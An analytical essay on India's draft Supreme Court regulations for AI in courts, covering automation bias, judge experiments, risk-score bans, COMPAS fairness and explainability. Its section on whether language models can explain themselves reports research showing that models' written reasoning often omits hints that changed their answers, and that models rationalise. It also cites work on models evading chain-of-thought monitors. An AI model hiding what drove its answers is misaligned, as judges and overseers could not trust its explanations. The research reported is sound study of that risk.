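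Two submissions on the draft question whether human review will work. *Comments on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (Reddy, 2026), written for the Takshashila Institution, a policy research body in Bengaluru, argues that supervisors become less vigilant just as a system becomes more reliable. Reddy adds that a judicial officer who reviews hundreds of case summaries is not an effective safeguard. Mishra and colleagues go further, arguing that having a human in the loop will lead to acceptance by default, and that the human may serve mainly to legitimise the machine's output.

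Recent experiments give this objection only partial support. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied uncontested debt claims in Los Angeles. Before a court grants such a claim, its staff must check the creditor's papers against a list of legal requirements. The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each case. Some students, chosen at random, also saw an AI assistant's recommendations with supporting quotations from the case file.

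Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements, a relative gain of 6 per cent, and took about 26 per cent less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. This automation bias reduced accuracy by less than the correct advice raised it. In 18 of the cases, the creditor had asked the court for more than its original claim allowed. Unaided students rejected 61 per cent of these requests, and students with the assistant rejected 94 per cent.

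These were good conditions for human review. The questions had definite answers, and the assistant pointed the students to quotations they could check. A judge weighing a witness's credibility has no such quotation. The students also had more time than the court's own staff, who spend about four minutes on a case. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have stopped them, which suggests that superficial approval is an old problem.

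*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 1,559 working trial judges in Pakistan, where trial courts resemble India's in their common-law origins and heavy caseloads. The judges were randomly divided into three groups. One group of 1,197 received JudgeGPT, a chatbot with access to Pakistani judgments and statutes, and were trained to use it. Another 180 received the chatbot but took only a general course on law and technology, and the remaining 182 took that course without receiving the chatbot. In a district with a median share of judges who had both the chatbot and the training in its use, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3 per cent over the average.

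The researchers also read the judges' prompts. Nearly 60 per cent asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. In another fifth, the judge delegated the substance of the work, asking the chatbot to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. These judges knew that they remained responsible, and the specific training had warned about invented citations, so a rule like regulation 4 would probably not stop such requests in India.

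The effect on the quality of justice is less certain. The rate of appeals did not rise and may have fallen slightly, but the court data cover only one year after the training began, which is too short to show how many judgments higher courts will reverse. A language model compared pairs of opinions written by the same judge before and after the experiment. It rated the later opinion better in 59 per cent of pairs for judges with the chatbot and specific training, against 42 per cent for the group without it. The combined ratings of two Pakistani lawyers matched the model's about 71 per cent of the time. None of these measures shows whether a judge who delegated a decision then examined the answer.

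Other research suggests that judges often do not follow machines. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of AI in bail, sentencing and parole and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Much of that literature concerns software that gives the judge a risk score, which is easy to ignore. A fluent draft judgment saves a judge hours of work, so judges are probably more tempted to accept it.

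### Proposals for real scrutiny

Reddy would address automation bias before a court approves a tool. Regulation 35 already requires an impact assessment that covers human-in-the-loop mechanisms. Reddy wants the assessment to test whether human review works, and proposes four requirements. The tool should show the uncertainty of each output, and its design should require more active review than clicking "approve". It should log how often officers accept and override its output, so that auditors can investigate an officer who never disagrees. Officers should also be trained on automation bias.

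Showing a tool's uncertainty would help only if its confidence matched its accuracy. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a paper from the law department of Sunrise University, found that language models gave wrong legal verdicts with near-maximum confidence. A confidence score next to such an answer would make matters worse. In the paper's survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had encountered fabricated citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 for checking AI output, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. Bad experiences may have taught them to check, which would be a reason to show judges real errors in training. Alternatively, students who check more may simply find more fabricated citations.

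The log of overrides is the more useful idea, but its results would need careful interpretation, because an officer who accepts every suggestion may be careless or may have an excellent tool. Auditors could tell the difference by occasionally inserting a known error and checking whether the officer catches it. The log also raises legal problems. Regulation 20(1)(g) forbids using AI for continuous monitoring of judicial officers unless a law specifically authorises it, and a record of every suggestion a judge rejected could reveal confidential deliberations, contrary to regulation 20(1)(i). Because High Courts supervise trial judges, a judge who knew that a low override rate looked bad might also reject good suggestions just to raise it. Figures for a whole court, or for registry staff only, would avoid most of these problems but would not identify an individual judge who approves everything.

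Mishra and colleagues at JNU focus on the litigant. They would have the court tell the parties that the judge consulted AI, what kind of output it gave, and whether the judge followed it. The judgment would be assessed on its own reasoning, and the judge should not have to give reasons merely for departing from the tool. This protection is sensible, because otherwise disagreeing with the AI would take more work than following it.

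Judges could object that this exposes their deliberations. A judge who tries out an argument with a law clerk does not have to report the clerk's opinion, and a losing litigant who learned that the AI had favoured their side would almost certainly appeal. For litigants, the proposal may not go far enough, because someone told that the judge followed the output still cannot tell whether the judge read the file first. The parties could check more if they received the output itself, at least for summaries of evidence, because they know the file and would notice omissions. They could correct a summary before the judgment, and sharing it would expose much less of the judge's thinking than disclosing an AI opinion on who should win.

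### Why reserve judgment to humans

One argument for the rule is that courts' legitimacy depends on losing parties accepting the result, and people seem less willing to accept a machine's ruling. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people perceive machine adjudication as less fair than human judging. Its two experiments, with 7,651 participants, compared sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which 264 participants rated a decision after learning who had made it. They rated AI judges as significantly less fair than human judges in their procedure and their treatment of people, but viewed joint human and AI decisions much like human ones.

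That result supports the draft's arrangement, in which AI advises and a judge decides. It also raises a concern about automation bias, because if a human's involvement is enough to make a decision seem fair, the public could keep trusting a court whose judges approved everything the AI produced.

Another argument is that a judge has to explain the result to the losing side, and a higher court uses the explanation to look for mistakes. A language model can also give reasons for a judgment, but research that Worledge and colleagues cite found that a model's explanation does not necessarily match how it reached its answer. A person can also respond to a plea that nobody anticipated. Sahdev gives the example of a rejected bank customer, who can explain the circumstances or point out a clerical error to the manager, and argues that algorithms deny people this chance.

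The argument from accountability is that someone must answer for a wrong decision. A High Court can question a trial judge, as it did in the Vijayawada case, but it cannot usefully question the software. Regulation 8(1) relies on this argument. However, this approach can put all the blame on an officer who had little chance of finding the error, such as an omission in the summary of a long file. This is fair only if the officer has time to check, and many Indian trial courts have too few judges and too little time.

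### Tests of AI as a judge

These arguments usually compare AI with a careful, impartial judge. Real judges are less consistent, and in some recent tests language models have applied the law more reliably.

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had carried out with 61 American federal judges. The imaginary case concerned a woman who suffered $750,000 worth of pain and other non-economic harm in a car accident. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law did not, so the judges had to decide which state's law applied. The eight versions of the materials varied in which of the two states the accident happened in, whether the woman or the driver was more sympathetic, and whether the court had to follow a firm rule (the law of the place of the accident) or a looser standard (the law of the state most closely connected to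 the case).

The judges followed the law 52 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5 received each version of the same materials 25 times and followed the law in all 200 runs. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time. Most of the human judges still wrote reasonable opinions to support their answers. This weakens the argument from reasons, because it suggests that a judge's explanation can also be a respectable justification for a result reached in some other way.

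Only 31 per cent of the judges applied the cap, although the law required 46 per cent to do so. Posner and Saran suggest that the judges were reluctant to deny a badly injured person full compensation, and that a loose standard gave them more freedom to avoid doing so. They also doubt whether the standard always had the single correct answer that the scoring assumed. Some of the answers scored as errors may therefore have been legitimate judgment. If judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid injustice, and the law develops as a result, a machine that never departs from the rule could do harm.

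Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), points in the same direction. They gave the older GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had also decided. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, as law students had done, whereas the judges were influenced by sympathy.

Sentencing is harder to score because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the average of the judges' sentences as its benchmark, and every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence that the models are consistent, which matters to a defendant whose punishment would otherwise depend on the judge assigned to the case. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because a program that gave everyone the average sentence would score perfectly, and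 a judge who departs from the average may have noticed something important about the defendant.

Models do worse when the law is unsettled. Oisin Suttle and David Lillis, two researchers in Ireland, tested them on appeals that had divided judges in Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*, four language models of varying quality wrote the best arguments for each side, and other models then acted as judges, to test whether they favoured the more skilful advocate regardless of the merits. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports Suttle's conclusion that the arguments put to the models substantially shaped their legal conclusions. An AI judge of this kind would favour whichever party could afford the better lawyer or the better AI. Human judges are open to persuasion too, and have to be,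 so the result counts against AI only if the models are more easily swayed than people.

The two sets of results are compatible because the accident case had a fairly definite answer, at least under the firm rule, while the split appeals had divided experienced judges. Posner and Saran also cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme in which some older models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions even when asked the same thing repeatedly. Practical trials have also been disappointing. Ireland's Courts Service assessed an AI assistant for judges in June 2026 and did not consider it fit for purpose, according to the Irish Examiner's *'A powerful tool'*.

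On this evidence, the case for letting AI decide disputes is strongest when they are routine and the rules are clear. Delay strengthens that case, because the right to a human judge is worth less to someone who waits years for one, and the backlog in India's trial courts is still growing. Regulation 20 would bar an AI from ruling even on a small contract debt where both parties consent and can appeal to a judge. Its prohibitions have no exception for consent, and no Chief Justice could relax them for a pilot project. A court could still test such a system under regulation 36, in an isolated environment and without using the results in any real case.

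## The bans on scoring people and on systems that cannot be explained

The Supreme Court of India's draft lets a judge take advice from AI on most questions, but it bans some kinds of AI even as advice. Regulation 20(1)(d) bans risk scoring, which means giving a person a number or category that estimates how likely they are to do something, such as reoffend. Regulation 20(1)(f) bans any other use of AI to predict a person's conduct. Regulation 20(1)(e) bans opaque or unexplainable systems where a party's rights or liberty are at stake. No Chief Justice could relax these bans. Regulation 16(1) contains a related ban on predicting how a dispute will end, but that ban has weaker protection.

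### What the scoring bans cover

The definition of risk scoring covers any score that "purports to estimate" the probability of some future behaviour. Regulation 20(1)(d) bans such scoring for any purpose in court processes and gives four examples: flight risk, reoffending, eligibility for bail, and the credibility of parties or witnesses. Credibility does not fit the definition, because whether a witness has told the truth is not future behaviour. A court would probably apply the ban to credibility scores anyway, since the clause names credibility and the draft allows departures from its definitions where the context requires.

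National Law University, Jodhpur's *Recommendation on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts* (2026) asks the committee to also ban systems that infer emotions or psychological states. This would close a gap, because a program that labelled a witness "nervous" would give no probability or verdict on credibility, but a judge could easily draw a conclusion from the label. The submission is less consistent about scoring itself. It argues for rules graded by risk instead of a blanket ban, yet its table of risk levels puts the scoring of litigants in the worst category, with punishment for breaches.

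Regulation 20(1)(f) covers predictions even when they are not scores. A judge who asked a chatbot whether an accused person was likely to threaten witnesses would break this rule even if the chatbot answered in prose. The clause also protects lawyers, because it covers the parties' "legal representatives".

The ban on risk scoring would cover even a simple formula that the court had published in full, so it is wider than the ban on "black-box" scoring that Sahdev attributed to the court.

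Both clauses still allow judges to make their own predictions about a person's future conduct. An Indian judge deciding bail has to consider whether the accused may abscond, tamper with evidence or influence witnesses, and under the draft would do so without statistical help.

The draft is less clear about risk scores produced outside the court. Regulation 2 applies the rules to AI in the functions of courts, but National Law University, Jodhpur points out that police departments, forensic laboratories and tax authorities can produce risk profiles with AI and then file them. Suppose a police report opposing bail says software rates the accused "high risk". The accused could argue that this brings risk scoring into a court process, which the draft defines to include evidence handling. The police could reply that regulation 20(1)(h) allows AI-generated evidence if they disclose that AI generated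 it. The university would extend the regulations to such material. Without that change, the rules might ban a score produced by the court's software but allow the same score from police software.

### How a risk score works

To build a risk score, a developer collects records of past defendants, such as their age, charge and earlier convictions, along with whether each was arrested again or missed a court date within a set period. Software works out which facts were associated with these outcomes and gives each fact a weight. For a new defendant, the program combines the weighted facts into a score. The score is based on how people with similar records behaved, and cannot show what that defendant will do. Someone also has to choose the cut-off for a "high" score, and so decide how many people it is acceptable to wrongly label high-risk and how many to wrongly label low-risk.

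The best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which the American company Northpointe sold to courts and prison services. It rates defendants from 1 to 10. *Commitments Without Architecture* (Shekhar and Shyam, 2026) uses the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose sentencing judge had seen his COMPAS score, to explain why India should ban such tools. Loomis could not examine how the program had weighed the facts about him because Northpointe treated the method as a trade secret.

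Their account leaves out how the case ended. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, but not to let the score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits. The trial judge had said that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The ruling is close to the draft's general approach to sentencing advice, in which AI is one input and a human judge decides. The committee has gone further than Wisconsin on risk scores by excluding them.

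Shekhar and Shyam rely on Article 21 of the Constitution, which protects life and personal liberty and which Indian courts read as guaranteeing a fair hearing. An accused person who cannot see the factors behind a score cannot answer it, and they argue that a decision with a hidden basis is not a reasoned one. This is a strong objection to secret scores but does not apply to open ones. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Courts could print such a formula on one page. To justify banning open scores too, the committee needs reasons that apply even when everyone can see how a score works.

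### The conflict between two kinds of fairness

One such reason came from a dispute about COMPAS and race. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared defendants' scores in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 44.9 per cent of Black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that the tool was fair because a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for defendants of any race.

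An invented example shows that both findings can be true at once. In two groups of 100 people, 50 people in the first and 20 in the second will reoffend. A tool flags 60 per cent of the future reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of its flags in each group are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People who will not reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 30 | 12 |
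| Everyone the tool flags | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool flags wrongly | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders with a wrong flag | 40% | 10% |

The tool correctly flags 60 per cent of the 50 reoffenders in group A, which is 30 people. Those 30 make up 60 per cent of its flags, so it flags 50 people in total, including 20 who will not reoffend. Those 20 are 40 per cent of the group's non-reoffenders. The same calculation for group B gives 8 wrong flags among 80 non-reoffenders, or 10 per cent. A person who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in group A as in group B, although the tool identifies the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are equally reliable.

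The general formula for the share of non-reoffenders with a wrong flag is

b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p × c

where b is the group's reoffending rate, p is the share of flags that are right, and c is the share of reoffenders that the tool flags. With p and c both at 0.6, the last two terms multiply to 0.4. The first term is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, which gives 40 and 10 per cent. The gap comes entirely from the different reoffending rates.

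Changing the tool to fix this unfairness creates another. To lower group A's rate of wrong flags to 10 per cent, the tool could wrongly flag only 5 people in that group. If 60 per cent of its flags still had to be right, it could then identify only 7 or 8 of the 50 reoffenders, instead of 30. If it still identified 30, about 86 per cent of its flags in group A would be right, compared with 60 per cent in group B, and a judge who treated all flags alike would be too lenient towards one group or too harsh towards the other. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) and *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) prove that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

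A human judge who detained exactly the same people as the software would wrongly detain the same 40 and 10 per cent. An auditor can measure a tool's errors, and a court can then decide which kind of fairness to give up, whereas nobody normally keeps such figures for a judge. But a tool applies one choice to every defendant in a state, so an error in that choice affects far more people than one judge's error would.

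The reoffending rates may be misleading because researchers usually count new arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the suspect. If officers watch one community more closely, more of its members will be arrested again, and the software will associate belonging to that community, or living in the same area, with a higher risk. National Law University, Jodhpur warns that Indian crime records can reflect social and economic bias, and that software trained on them may present that bias as an objective result. Regulation 6 forbids AI that perpetuates bias on grounds such as caste, religion or economic status, but does not state which of the competing measures of fairness a court should use.

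Takshashila accepts that some bias will remain in any system trained on historical data. It wants courts to test each tool's performance separately by caste, religion, sex and the other grounds in regulation 6, with the strictest limits where liberty is at stake. It still supports the bans on risk scoring and predictive profiling, because these uses have caused demonstrable harm in other countries. Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* points out that the committee has avoided the COMPAS debate by excluding comparable tools. The ban means Indian courts don't have to choose explicitly between kinds of fairness in bail and sentencing, though judges working without these tools still make that choice implicitly.

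### The case for a good bail score

The best argument against the ban is that judges predict badly, which harms defendants. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a program on arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They found that judges had released almost half of the 1 per cent of defendants with the highest predicted risk, while jailing many whose predicted risk was low.

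Comparing the program with the judges was difficult because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release many more people than others. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the program to choose which of them to jail as well until the total share jailed matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results with those of the stricter judges.

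In the simulations, jailing the same number of people but choosing them by predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court, the only risk that New York law told bail judges to consider. The simulations also showed that the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

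Gains of this size would matter a great deal in India, where the National Crime Records Bureau's *Prison Statistics India 2022* counted 434,302 prisoners awaiting or undergoing trial, about three-quarters of all prisoners. If a program could identify even a tenth of them as safe to release, more than 43,000 people could go home.

But the simulations assume that the program's ranking decides who goes to jail, and results have been much worse when judges receive the score only as advice. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) studied Kentucky after it required bail judges to consider a risk score. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

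In a randomised experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) found that the recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail. The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, which contrasts with the New York results. However, the Wisconsin tool was a short points system, while the New York program was a more complex model fitted to local records.

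Judges also differ in how well they decide when they override a score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 per cent did better in both accuracy and fairness.

These results make the ban easier to defend than it would be on the New York figures alone. The large gains depend on judges following the program, which would come close to the decisions by algorithm "alone" that regulation 20(1)(b) forbids. The draft could have allowed scores as advice that judges were free to ignore, but that approach has so far brought modest benefits. The evidence is also American, and a scoring program for India would have to be trained on Indian arrests and bail orders.

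The ban is easier to justify now than as a permanent rule. Regulation 20 has no exception for a tool that has been shown to work on Indian data, so the committee would have to amend the regulations before courts could use one. Researchers outside the courts could still study old bail records, since they would not be using the results in a court process. Such a study would show whether the ban was keeping many people in jail unnecessarily.

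### Forecasts that help a court plan its day

Regulations 20(1)(d) and (f) would also affect ordinary scheduling. Absent witnesses and parties delay many Indian cases, and a listing tool could estimate who is likely to be missing so that courts don't reserve time for hearings that cannot go ahead. But the definition of risk scoring includes failure to appear in court as an example, and the ban applies whatever the purpose. A tool that gave each witness a probability of attending would break regulation 20(1)(d), and one that predicted which lawyers would ask for an adjournment would break regulation 20(1)(f).

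Forecasts about groups of cases should be lawful, because they do not concern any one person's conduct. A court could estimate that a fifth of Monday's hearings will not go ahead, or that land disputes take longer than cheque-bounce cases. A court that already uses forecasting software could keep estimating its workload, but would have to remove any function that predicts how particular lawyers or litigants will behave.

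Courts can reduce absences by sending everyone a reminder, which requires no prediction or scoring. *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (Fishbane, Ouss and Shah, 2020) found that text-message reminders cut missed court dates in New York City by 21 per cent.

### Predicting who will win

The proviso to regulation 16(1) forbids courts from deploying AI for "dispute-outcome prediction". National Law University, Jodhpur worries that the phrase could also cover forecasts of how long cases will last and where bottlenecks will form. That reading is possible but strained, since the length of a case is not its outcome. A clarification would do no harm, but the ban on predicting individual conduct is the stricter obstacle to scheduling tools, and the university does not raise it in this context.

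Outcome prediction is a field of research in India. In *ILDC for CJPE*, Malik, Sanjay and colleagues (2021) collected about 35,000 Supreme Court cases and removed the final decision from each. Their best model predicted the result correctly in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 94 per cent for legal experts. Newer models would probably do better. The task was easier than it sounds, because the text still contained the court's account of the facts and arguments, which a judge writes knowing how the case will end. The passages that the model relied on also differed significantly from those that the experts chose.

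The proviso covers tools that assist court processes, so a law firm could still use prediction software to advise a client. A court could not offer the same forecast to both sides to encourage a settlement, even in a routine accident claim where the usual range of compensation is well known. This is a drawback for parties without lawyers, who would gain most from a free and neutral estimate. One argument for the ban is that people may treat a forecast from the court's own software as the court's opinion and give up a good claim.

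Predictions are also difficult to separate from the advice that the draft permits. Regulation 20(1)(c) treats AI output on adjudicative questions as advisory, so a judge may apparently ask which side has the better case. A language model trained on judgments answers by producing similar text, which is close to forecasting what a court would hold. Applying the proviso strictly could therefore rule out much of the advice that regulation 20(1)(c) allows. The committee probably had in mind a tool that calculates a party's chance of winning, and it should say so.

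Mishra and colleagues fear that a Chief Justice could relax this ban, but regulation 56 protects the general principles in Chapter II, which include regulation 16. To relax the ban for a pilot project, a Chief Justice would have to argue that the general principle in regulation 16 is only the one in its heading, "Presumption in favour of responsible AI adoption", and that relaxing the proviso, as an exception to that presumption, would serve the principle. This argument is weak because the title of Chapter II describes everything in it as general principles. The same proviso also contains the rule that AI may not replace human decision-makers, and few judges would accept that a Chief Justice could suspend that rule.

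Mishra and colleagues are still right to want the ban moved to regulation 20. Under regulation 56, the Chief Justice who grants a relaxation also makes the initial judgment on whether it violates Chapter II. Moving the ban to regulation 20 would remove the need for that judgment. It would also give litigants a remedy, because the special right to complain to the court covers only the uses that regulation 20 prohibits. At present, a party harmed by a forbidden outcome prediction could use that procedure only if the tool also broke one of the bans in regulation 20.

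### What counts as an explanation

Regulation 20(1)(e) bans any "undisclosed, opaque, or unexplainable" system. The clause does not use the term "black box", which the draft defines as a system whose internal logic cannot be explained by rules or factors accessible to the user or the affected person.

The definition of explainability matters more. A system is explainable if it can, on request, give someone without specialist knowledge a comprehensible account of the "reasoning, factors, weightings, and process" behind a particular output. Supreme Court Observer attributes this requirement to regulation 7, but regulation 7 contains only a general duty that a system's functioning, inputs and decision logic be understandable. As the article notes, the parties get no separate right to demand an explanation each time a court uses AI.

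The definition requires an account of the process by which the system "arrived at" its output. It does not expressly require the account to be true, but it is better read that way, because a plausible invention does not describe that process and a false explanation would mislead a judge more than no explanation. If false accounts were allowed, every modern chatbot would pass, since any of them can produce a clear explanation of its answer. Whether a large language model could satisfy the stricter reading depends on how far its stated reasoning matches what happened inside it.

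### Whether language models can explain themselves

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before answering, which looks like the account that the draft requires. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether this reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

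A similar omission could easily happen in court. If a judge's prompt mentioned that the accused had been in prison before, and this affected the model's assessment of the evidence, the model might still cite only the evidence in its explanation. Neither the judge nor the accused could tell from the explanation that the prison record had mattered.

Other research is more favourable. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether one thing was larger than another, and then the reverse. A model that answers "yes" to both and gives a plausible argument each time is rationalising. GPT-4o-mini did so in 13 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language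 Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, found that written reasoning is more revealing when a task is too hard for the model to solve without it. A long legal analysis may therefore reflect the model's reasoning more faithfully than the hint experiment suggests. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the exact rates are out of date, but a judge reading one explanation still would not know whether it was faithful.

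Researchers can also look inside a model instead of relying on the explanation it gives. Interpretability research tries to identify which internal features lead to an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the columns and carrying the one, which did not match what the researchers had seen inside it.

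That study also shows how far interpretability is from meeting the draft's definition. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of the mechanism. Specialists needed hours to understand the results for very short prompts, while a case file can run to hundreds of pages. The draft also requires an account that a litigant can follow without specialist knowledge. Because the easily understood explanations may be untrue and the more reliable ones are partial and technical, no large language model would pass a strict test on this evidence.

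Judges do not fully meet such a test either. In the car accident experiment that Posner and Saran repeated, most of the American judges who misapplied the law still wrote reasonable opinions. A judge's reasons matter mainly because the losing party can challenge them on appeal, whether or not they describe how the judge reached the decision. When AI only assists, those reasons are still the judge's own, so courts need the tool to explain its output mostly where they cannot check it another way.

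### What a strict reading would do to permitted tools

Regulation 20(1)(e) bans unexplainable systems "in any Court process that may materially affect" a party's rights or liberty. The ban's scope depends partly on what "that may materially affect" describes. If it describes the court process, the ban covers almost everything in a live case, because hearings and judgments nearly always affect somebody's rights. If it describes the use of the system, the ban would not cover a tool that only reformats documents for a hearing.

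Even the narrower version would cover important tools. A mistranslated word in a witness statement, a mistake in a transcript or a missing precedent can affect a verdict. Regulation 19 permits AI for all this work, but software for translation, transcription and summarising generally runs on deep learning, which the draft associates with black boxes. Takshashila points out that there is no meaningful way to produce fluent translations or summaries at scale without generative AI. National Law University, Jodhpur concludes that requiring absolute explainability would in effect prohibit advanced generative tools throughout the courts.

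A judge would normally try to read the two regulations together, so that the ban does not cancel the permissions. This is difficult because regulation 20's prohibitions expressly prevail even over approvals under regulation 19(1). Regulation 7(3) supports a softer approach, because courts "shall" restrict opaque systems in high-risk applications affecting liberty or lawful rights, and a restriction is less than a ban. Yet regulation 20(1)(e) bans opaque systems in much the same situations. One way to reconcile them is to apply regulation 7(3) only where the effect on rights is not material, but then it would restrict "high-risk" uses that hardly affect anyone.

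Under the lenient reading, a program that only translates Hindi into English would fail because it cannot give an account of its reasoning, while a general chatbot doing the same translation would pass because it could write a paragraph justifying every word. Yet the translation program may well be more accurate, and a bilingual clerk can check its output against the original without knowing how it works.

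Shekhar and Shyam propose solving the problem by sorting AI into three tiers. Scheduling tools would be in the lowest tier and research, translation and transcription tools in the middle. Only the top tier, tools whose output affects bail, custody, sentencing or other orders on legal rights, would have to meet regulation 7's stricter explainability requirements. They note that the draft uses "high-risk" without defining it, so a court administrator introducing a transcription tool cannot tell which requirements apply. National Law University, Jodhpur makes a similar proposal. For lower-risk tools, it would accept documentation of the training data and proof of reliability instead of a full explanation.

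Tiers would exempt the translation tools from the ban, but the boundary between the top two tiers is unclear. Shekhar and Shyam define the top tier to include any output that indirectly affects an order about someone's rights. Legal research does this, but they place it in the middle tier. The invented precedents in the Vijayawada and Mumbai orders came from such research. Their scheme would also require amending regulation 20(1)(e), because a new classification under regulation 7 could not relax an absolute ban.

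A more useful test would be whether someone can check the output against an independent source. A clerk can compare a transcript with the recording, and a judge can look up a cited case. Nobody can check a bail score this way for a person who stays in jail, because that person has no chance to flee or return to court. Summaries can be checked, but finding an omission means reading the whole file. A rule based on this test would keep the ban on unexplainable tools only where courts could not verify the results.

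Somebody would still have to decide which tools are explainable enough. Mishra and colleagues want the regulations to adopt a recognised international standard for explainability and to name the person or body that applies it. They also object that the definition depends on somebody asking for an explanation, although their own proposed wording keeps "upon request". A named assessor would at least settle the question before a court starts using a tool. Otherwise the question might first come up after a trial, when a losing party argues that the court used a translation system nobody could explain.

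## What courts may use AI for, and how output must be checked

Regulation 19(1) of the Supreme Court of India's draft lists eleven purposes for which courts may use AI, from printing summonses to finding the precedents that a judge relies on. Before using AI for any of them, a court needs written approval from the Appropriate Authority, the body that approves its AI tools. Nominated officers must supervise the tool and verify its output. Four of the entries add a specific human check. The table groups the uses by how close they come to the merits of a case. This grouping is not in the draft.

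| Closeness to the merits | Permitted use | Specific check |
|---|---|---|
| Can shape the decision | (d) Legal research, finding precedents, verifying citations, summarising documents | None |
| | (b) Transcribing court proceedings | A Designated Officer must review the transcript and certify its accuracy |
| | (c) Translating judgments, orders, pleadings and other legal documents | A human must verify accuracy and fidelity to the original |
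| Can affect how a party's case proceeds | (a) Case management, cause lists, scheduling, docket prioritisation | None |
| | (f) Chatbots that explain court services and procedure | Humans must oversee how they function |
| | (g) Accessibility services, such as speech-to-text and Braille | None |
| | (h) Checking documents for authenticity and fraud in administrative processes | A human must review every output before the court acts on it |
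| Mainly office work | (e) Filing assistance, defect scrutiny, records, judicial resource allocation | None |
| | (i) Anonymising judgments and records for publication | None |
| | (j) Analysing court performance and backlogs | None |
| | (k) Generating standard forms, notices and summonses | None |

The list is illustrative, and regulation 19(2) lets the Appropriate Authority approve other uses. Listed and unlisted uses both need written approval, but for an unlisted use the Authority must also record its reasons, whether it approves or refuses. Under regulation 18 the Authority decides which areas of court work are open to AI, so a High Court could approve fewer than eleven uses.

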